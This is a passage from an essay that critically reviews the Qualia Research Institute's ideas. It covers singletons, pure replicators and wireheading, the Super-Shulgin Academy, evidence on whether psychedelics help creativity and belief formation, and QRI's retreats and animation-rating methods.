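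Giving every new mind the same ethic may even help create the singleton the League wants to prevent. Bostrom points out that a singleton needs no ruler and could arise from a single self-enforcing moral code that spread everywhere and was detailed enough to coordinate the whole of society. The League's code would qualify if the new minds came to outnumber everyone else and made the rest comply. Bostrom's singleton can also contain many independent agents with different goals. If the League replied that minds with one ethic may still disagree about almost everything else, that would be a better defence of a tolerant singleton than of its opposition to all singletons.

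The League expects some readers to say that its system is "already the result of a memetic Moloch uprising". Presumably this means that its rules prevailed because they spread well, whether or not they were right. The League answers that the system prevents any outcome that consistently produces suffering as part of its normal operation. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the charge, because rules that prevent suffering could still have crowded out better ones.

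Gómez Emilsson later became less hostile to singletons. In *Wireheading Done Right*, he still wanted to delay one for as long as possible, but he hoped Open Individualists might eventually bring about a good one that cared about the quality of experience. By December 2017, he thought the distant future would probably belong to what he called pure replicators unless people created a singleton early on.

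### Pure replicators

A pure replicator is an intelligence that does not care whether anyone's experiences, including its own, are pleasant or unpleasant. It has an advantage because it puts all its resources into surviving and reproducing, and none into making the world better. Gómez Emilsson worries less about exotic machines like this than about people whom competition turns into "empty shells of their former selves". He suggests that a colleague who takes modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, to maximise their income may already be changing in this way.

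He considers the objection that natural selection can produce only pure replicators, so everyone must already be one. He replies that pure replicators are by definition indifferent to how they feel, while most animals care a great deal. This answers the objection but makes the colleague a doubtful example, since people often work long hours to enjoy themselves later.

In *The Universal Plot*, he develops the idea into an argument about "consciousness vs. pure replicators", in which beings that care about feelings compete with beings that do not. Both choose systems to do their work. Suppose one system has an efficiency of 10 but suffers, with a feeling score of –5, while another has an efficiency of 9 and a feeling score of +5. A pure replicator considers only efficiency and chooses the first. An altruist who adds a fifth of the feeling score to the efficiency gets totals of 9 and 10, and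 chooses the second. If the two groups start out equal in number and multiply in proportion to the efficiency of the systems they choose, pure replicators will outnumber altruists ten to one after 22 rounds.

The result assumes that the suffering system is more efficient. If the happy system were more efficient, even pure replicators would fill the world with happy workers. Gómez Emilsson accepts this, and says that such a lucky universe would probably make him believe in a benevolent God. He thinks it more likely that pleasure and pain are each useful in some contexts, and wants to find out which tasks favour pleasure so that people can promote the societies and technologies that rely on it. This is a sensible answer, but it means that what is good for conscious beings need not conflict with what helps replicators spread.

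### Wireheading Done Right

Wireheading means altering the brain's reward system to be happy all the time. The standard warning is that mice with electrodes in their pleasure centres will stimulate themselves constantly and neglect food and sleep. Gómez Emilsson fears that people absorbed in a single kind of pleasure would become economically useless and lose out to pure replicators. He therefore proposes cycling through energetic "fast" euphoria, spiritual euphoria and relaxed "slow" euphoria. Enjoying one would temporarily dull the response to it and make the next easier to reach. His fictional couple, Leona and Link, are highly motivated in the morning, creative and spiritual in the afternoon, and deeply relaxed at night.

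They always remain above hedonic zero, so the League's rule for newly created minds becomes a goal for people who already exist. The academies would support themselves by selling their discoveries about pleasant states of consciousness, and might one day open a free library of every known state. Gómez Emilsson warns that this funding depends on public demand, because a society of pure replicators would have no use for the discoveries.

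He also asks why evolution has not already given people lasting bliss, if it is so useful. He suggests that happy, exploratory states may have used too many calories on the African savannah, whereas food is now plentiful. This addresses the energy bliss requires but not how feeling bad might be useful. Pain can warn of an injury, and people with plenty to eat still need that warning. Leona and Link would need to get the same information from changes between better and worse kinds of happiness, as Pearce proposes.

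In the comments on *Wireheading Done Right*, a reader named Pete asked whether anyone could follow the couple's routine with present-day drugs, exercise and relaxation techniques. Olmo Araiza Woolrich replied that the transitions between states seemed the hardest part, and that the surroundings would matter too. He saw problems with slipping into slow euphoria at sundown amid noise, mosquitoes and people arguing.

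## From story to research practice

### Four hundred researchers

Less than two months after the League's notice appeared, Gómez Emilsson wrote another story, *Peaceful Qualia* (Qualia Computing, 29 March 2016). It presents the academy as one of three ways to organise consciousness research, but he recommends a different one. The story is set some time between 2050 and 2200, when research on consciousness is popular but only a few hubs study the stranger states full-time. At the Super-Shulgin Academy, everyone does the same activity. At a second kind of hub, some researchers explore while others stay permanently sober and take objective measurements. With no experience of their own to judge by, the sober researchers give the explorers little credit.

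The description of the academy is odd, since the League's grid of linked brains did divide the work. Gómez Emilsson also doesn't explain what goes wrong when everyone does the same job, but his preferred design suggests that nobody then has the task of standing back to build models.

That design belongs to the Bienavi Institute, whose 400 researchers work in ten units of 40. Each unit chooses its own mix of roles, and people try several roles until one suits them. The Turing module designs experiments, models how the mind processes information in each state of consciousness, and looks for computations that the mind does well in a particular state. Its members must know altered states well enough to talk to seasoned explorers, but need not be seasoned explorers themselves. This requirement is meant to prevent the mistrust found at the second kind of hub.

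The Shulgin module explores broadly. Its members spend between a week and a month on each new method, catalogue what they find and move on, even if they enjoyed it. The Lilly module explores promising regions in depth and follows strange effects as far as they lead. Without this follow-up, the Shulgins would never learn how valuable their discoveries were, but the Lillys also need guidance because they could otherwise get stuck somewhere unimportant.

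Two anecdotes illustrate the difference. Alexander and Ann Shulgin once watched a clock appear to slow towards a complete stop, and Alexander distracted himself because he feared nobody would be able to start time again. When the writer Terence McKenna and his brother Dennis heard a voice on psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, they did everything they could to amplify it. Dennis became psychotic for several days while Terence looked after him. The institute wants people of both temperaments, and sometimes adds philosophers and physicists to turn the findings into a single theory.

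The academy's great project is world peace. The researchers combine the experience of universal oneness with rational reflection and lasting warmth towards others, and eventually put the treatment into a pill called The One. Countries adopt it because cooperative populations do better economically. The researchers never come to believe they are messiahs, supposedly because they work methodically, and they have a chemical switch that returns them to normal. Gómez Emilsson calls the story an "intuition pump" and not a formal argument, and these safeguards are among the things he assumes.

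The academy itself survived as a term at QRI, which dates from December 2018, according to EA Forum's *Qualia Research Institute*. QRI defines it as a future intellectual society that studies consciousness empirically and has five functions:

1. training consciousness researchers and psychonauts (people who explore altered states on purpose);
2. investigating the computational trade-offs between states of consciousness;
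3. finding socially useful applications for exotic states;
4. practising the craft of creating extremely blissful experiences;
5. maintaining a "full-stack memeplex" that fits the latest findings into a theory of everything.

The list no longer includes an intelligence explosion. The second and third functions still involve recruitment, but none of the functions requires improved minds to keep improving themselves. The fifth function is new and a little worrying. A full-stack memeplex is a set of ideas that answers most of the questions people ask, as a religion does. QRI thinks its own work contains one, and also points out that such sets of ideas can spread without being true.

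### How trips entrench beliefs

Gómez Emilsson addressed that danger in a May 2021 talk to the Oxford Psychedelic Society, which he wrote up on Qualia Computing as *Healing Trauma with Neural Annealing*. Metalworkers anneal a metal by heating it and letting it cool slowly, so that its atoms settle into a more orderly arrangement. Computer scientists use a similar method to keep a search from getting stuck in local optima. While the search is "hot", it can accept changes that make the solution worse, but it accepts fewer of them as it cools. Michael Johnson, another co-founder of QRI, applied the idea to the brain in 2019. On this theory, a psychedelic adds energy to brain activity and loosens its established patterns. As the energy falls, the brain settles into new patterns that conflict less with one another.

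*Peaceful Qualia* had already described something similar, called "qualia annealing", and treated the result as a more consistent mind. By 2021 Gómez Emilsson was also stressing that a mind can become more consistent by becoming more wrong. He suggests that every change in the brain's resonance patterns has a matching change in its beliefs. Someone who meets a blissful being on DMT, a powerful and short-acting psychedelic, may therefore come away calmer and convinced that the being exists, and resisting the belief would feel unpleasant. He hopes to formalise this link so that people can test it.

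Gómez Emilsson borrows two terms from statistics for the ways psychedelic exploration can go wrong. In overfitting, which he associates with DMT, people build elaborate beliefs out of the details of their visions. In underfitting, which he associates with the related drug 5-MeO-DMT, they reduce everything to one simple idea, such as that we are all God. His examples of overfitting include a psychiatrist who took DMT daily and asked hospital staff for an exorcism, and a man who stabbed his ceiling to get at the little beings he saw. Both are extreme, and he says he cannot verify the second, which comes from a question-and-answer site. He also knows of someone who took 5-MeO-DMT every day for six months and still has a technically demanding job. These cases don't show how often explorers lose their judgement.

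In the talk, Gómez Emilsson compares three ways of doing psychedelic research. In the laboratory model, scientists who have not had the experiences give questionnaires to participants who rarely talk to each other. This model produces good brain scans but discards most of what participants noticed. The lone psychonaut notices a great deal, but each trip tends to deepen the beliefs left by earlier ones, until those beliefs shape the next trip. In the think-tank model, which QRI uses, technically minded explorers compare notes over several years and build models that others can criticise. Gómez Emilsson regards the three as complementary, but thinks the third deserves attention because so few people have tried it.

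He then describes the academy again, this time as a "truth-seeking psychonaut" community. He argues that to create one, people need an adequate model of how exotic states change beliefs, or they will lose their critical faculties. This accounts for the risk much better than the sermon in which the founder trusted a mystical experience to make people cooperate. But a group solves only part of the problem. Its members can correct beliefs that are peculiar to one explorer, but QRI's think tank rests on "common background philosophical assumptions", and if trips entrench beliefs, they will presumably entrench shared ones too.

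### Can altered states do useful work?

The best-known evidence is from 1966, when Willis Harman and James Fadiman, two researchers in California, gave mescaline to 27 professional men in groups of three or four. The 2018 proposal *Psychedelic Turk* cites this as a case of the drug helping scientists, engineers and designers with real technical problems, "with very positive outcomes". But the experiment was a pilot study with no control group, and the organisers encouraged the men to expect creative success. Some of them might have made the same progress without the drug, given the same encouragement and a day to work on their problem.

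In *Spontaneous and Deliberate Creative Cognition During and After Psilocybin Exposure* (2021), Natasha Mason and colleagues gave 60 people either psilocybin or a placebo. While the drug was active, those on psilocybin felt they were having more creative insights but did worse on creativity tests. A week later, they came up with more novel ideas. If that delayed benefit is real, it fits the League's advice to enter a strange state and do the thinking afterward, but it does not suggest that people think better in the state itself.

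Many people microdose, regularly taking psychedelics in amounts too small to cause a trip, because they hope to work better. *Self-blinding citizen science to explore psychedelic microdosing* (2021) reports a study in which volunteers concealed from themselves whether they were taking a microdose or a placebo. Balázs Szigeti, who led the study, said at a QRI fundraiser, recorded in Qualia Computing's *QRI Research Revealed*, that microdosing was no better than placebo. The finding counts against the popular claim that microdosing improves productivity, but the academy's claims concern much stranger states than a microdose produces.

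QRI has looked for tasks on which an altered state has a built-in advantage. Its main example is psychedelic cryptography, which hides a message so that only people in a certain state can read it. *How to secretly communicate with people on LSD* explains that psychedelics make after-images linger. A video can therefore show a picture one thin column at a time. A sober viewer sees only the current column, while someone on a psychedelic still sees enough of the earlier ones to make out part of the picture. In 2023 QRI held a contest for such videos. Its aim, according to Psychedelic News Wire's *Psychedelic Cryptography Contest Winners Announced*, was to show the "specific information-processing advantages" of psychedelics.

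The contest shows that a state can help with one task while making many others harder. But the contestants designed the task around a known side effect, and a simple program could put the columns side by side without after-images. Some of QRI's other examples are less contrived. QRI describes a moving animation that looks mostly still to sober people, while people on psychedelics can see the movement. A 2026 write-up by Sasha Putilin, listed by QRI, reports that 5-MeO-DMT sometimes cancels the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks bigger or smaller depending on the circles around it. Judging a circle's size more accurately is a real gain, but it falls far short of greater intelligence.

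*Psychedelic Turk* proposed a way to search for more important tasks. Amazon's Mechanical Turk pays people to do short jobs online, and the proposed platform would let customers choose workers by their state of consciousness. It would first give a sample of the job to people in various states, then send the rest to whichever group did best. Customers might pay a lot for a "mathematician on DMT", but few would want someone on a large dose of LSD to look at their tax return.

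This is closer to a procedure for recruitment than anything in the League's notice, because it compares states on the same task and selects among them by the results. It would need safeguards that the proposal lacks. People who choose to work on LSD differ from people who do not, so the platform would have to test the same workers sober. Even then, the workers would know which state they were in. The proposal does include a grimmer possibility, that the most efficient states are very unpleasant. Competition would then push minds into suffering, as it does among pure replicators.

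### Can explorers trust what they find?

Pearce doubted that psychonauts are any cleverer than other people, partly because their experiences might overwhelm them or, rarely, damage their brains. He still believed that psychedelics gave them far more evidence about the mind, but he worried that this evidence was too rich for existing language and concepts, so explorers could not fit it into a coherent picture of the world. In 2021, Gómez Emilsson worried instead that they would fit it into a picture too easily.

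Research on belief change partly supports the second fear. In *Psychedelics Alter Metaphysical Beliefs* (2021), Christopher Timmermann and colleagues surveyed people before and after they used psychedelics. On average, respondents moved away from the view that everything is physical and towards panpsychism, the view that mind is present throughout nature. The shifts lasted at least six months, and more impressionable people tended to shift further. The survey doesn't show whether the new beliefs are false. But people can adopt a philosophy after taking a drug without having learned anything that supports it, and these respondents moved in the direction of QRI's own philosophy.

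A feeling of insight can also mislead sober people. In *The Dark Side of Eureka* (2020), Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues asked participants to judge claims in which one word was scrambled. When people solved the anagram with a sudden "aha", they rated the claim as more likely to be true, though the anagram had no bearing on its truth. In *An Integrated Theory of False Insights and Beliefs under Psychedelics* (2024), Hugh McGovern and colleagues argued that psychedelics could produce the same error on a larger scale. This is still a theory, but it would explain why Mason's volunteers felt more insightful while performing worse.

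Expectations also affect the experiences. Bial Foundation's *What happens when meditation intersects with psychedelics* (2026) describes a randomised trial at a three-day mindfulness retreat, where half the participants took DMT with harmine, a plant compound. With or without the drugs, their experiences had a common foundation but differed in intensity and focus, and reflected context, expectations and cultural framing. *Mindfulness and psychedelics*, apparently about the same trial, reports 40 participants, all experienced meditators, so skill at observing one's own mind evidently does not remove the influence of the setting.

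QRI's main precaution is to separate how an experience felt from what it was about. In its glossary, QRI values a report of flashes at 30 hertz with a slow echo over a report that an alien recommended learning the guitar. This is sensible because a person can describe the flashes accurately without believing in the alien. The rule helps less when explorers already know which patterns a theory predicts.

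Gómez Emilsson sometimes considers whether the aliens are real. In 2021 he thought it unlikely that DMT beings existed outside the mind but said evidence could persuade him. In *Steelmanning the Reptilians (and Still Not Buying the Lore)*, an undated Qualia Computing post, he calls himself agnostic about at least some of them. His friend Niffe Hermansson, a researcher at the Trace Institute, has suggested testing whether the beings respond to information hidden from the person who meets them. A being that could reliably report a hidden number would be hard to dismiss as a product of annealing.

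### The retreats

The closest QRI has come to an academy is a series of invitation-only retreats run by its High Energy Awareness Research Team (HEART). The first two took place in Brazil and Canada in 2023. In *2026 Retreat*, QRI announced eight weeks in Tepoztlán, Mexico, with 8 to 15 people present at a time, to investigate what kind of physical medium the brain uses to compute. QRI's working hypothesis, which is far from mainstream, is that the brain is something like an optical computer running on liquid crystal.

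The team recruits accomplished meditators, artists who recreate altered states on screen, and people trained in mathematics, computing or physics. The mix resembles the Bienavi Institute more than the original academy, except that many of the theorists also explore. In Tepoztlán they compared 5-MeO-DMT with the jhānas, eight stages of deep absorption in Buddhist meditation. Gómez Emilsson presented the work that October at a conference in Denmark and describes it in Qualia Computing's *QRI Copenhagen Meetup on October 23rd; and Reflections on Models of Consciousness^7* (2026).

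Their main method is parametrized dynamic phenomenology. Researchers generate animations from a grid of oscillators that pulse and influence their neighbours. A setting called the coupling kernel determines whether neighbours tend to pulse together or in opposition. Participants rate how closely each animation resembles a state they have experienced, and the researchers work out which settings match which state. In a 2025 pilot, more than 200 experienced psychonauts rated animations. Gómez Emilsson hypothesised that under DMT each oscillator opposes its nearest neighbours, producing competing patches of order, and that under 5-MeO-DMT all the oscillators tend to synchronise. He calls the preliminary results very promising and says a few features are enough to tell which drug an animation matches.

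This clearly improves on Shulgin's plus signs, which recorded only how strong an experience was. The ratings show that people associate certain patterns with certain drugs, but they may have learned some of those associations from psychedelic art or from QRI. People may also misremember their experiences. *Exploring 5-MeO-DMT as a pharmacological model for deconstructed consciousness*, by researchers outside QRI, warns of the limits of questionnaires that people fill in afterwards. In Tepoztlán, QRI tried to reduce this problem by collecting ratings soon after the experiences, and two advanced meditators interviewed participants to decide which jhāna each had reached.

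QRI prefers many quick experiments to a few large ones. In Brazil, participants wandered through a house full of laptops and tried about a hundred approaches in an hour. Gómez Emilsson admits that this yields little data on any one approach, but thinks it directs attention to the largest effects. The method is reasonable for finding ideas but poor for confirming them, because about five in every hundred experiments with no real effect would still pass the usual 5 per cent significance test by chance. Averaging the reports of 25 people, the size of the group he thanks for the 2026 study, would cut their independent random errors to a fifth but would not reduce any bias they shared.

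QRI defends its approach by arguing that ordinary science misses too much. On Qualia Computing, it compares researchers who ignore exotic states to physicists who study matter only at room temperature and never look at the sun or at superfluid helium. The comparison is a good argument for studying extremes, but physicists can use instruments that their experiments don't alter, whereas QRI's explorers observe and judge exotic states with the brains they are altering. QRI also blames academic culture, and says that one well-known psychedelic research centre officially discouraged its staff from discussing their own trips in public.

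Much of the praise for QRI comes from people close to it. At the November 2025 fundraiser, which sought $1.5 million for the following year's research, Scott Alexander called QRI amazing and said that understanding consciousness takes people who are brilliant, focused and "extremely crazy". He and Pearce have both sat on its advisory board since 2021. Szigeti, friendly but more guarded, compared QRI to his own microdosing project, which also began outside the system, and said he was not sure where QRI was going. Unlike the animation ratings, his project had a placebo condition.

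QRI no longer seems to present its work under the academy's name. It describes HEART in terms of a "think-tank approach" and a "dojo for psychonauts", and the 2021 talk is the latest dated occasion on which Gómez Emilsson clearly presents a Super-Shulgin Academy as something to create. The functions in the glossary are still recognisable, though. The retreats train explorers and compare states, and Gómez Emilsson has co-founded ClusterFree, which campaigns for access to psychedelics as a treatment for cluster headaches, an exceptionally painful condition.

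By October 2026, QRI had published a first batch of essays and simulations from the Tepoztlán retreat. Gómez Emilsson promises a more rigorous analysis next, and then as much of the anonymised data as possible, so that researchers who did not attend can examine it.
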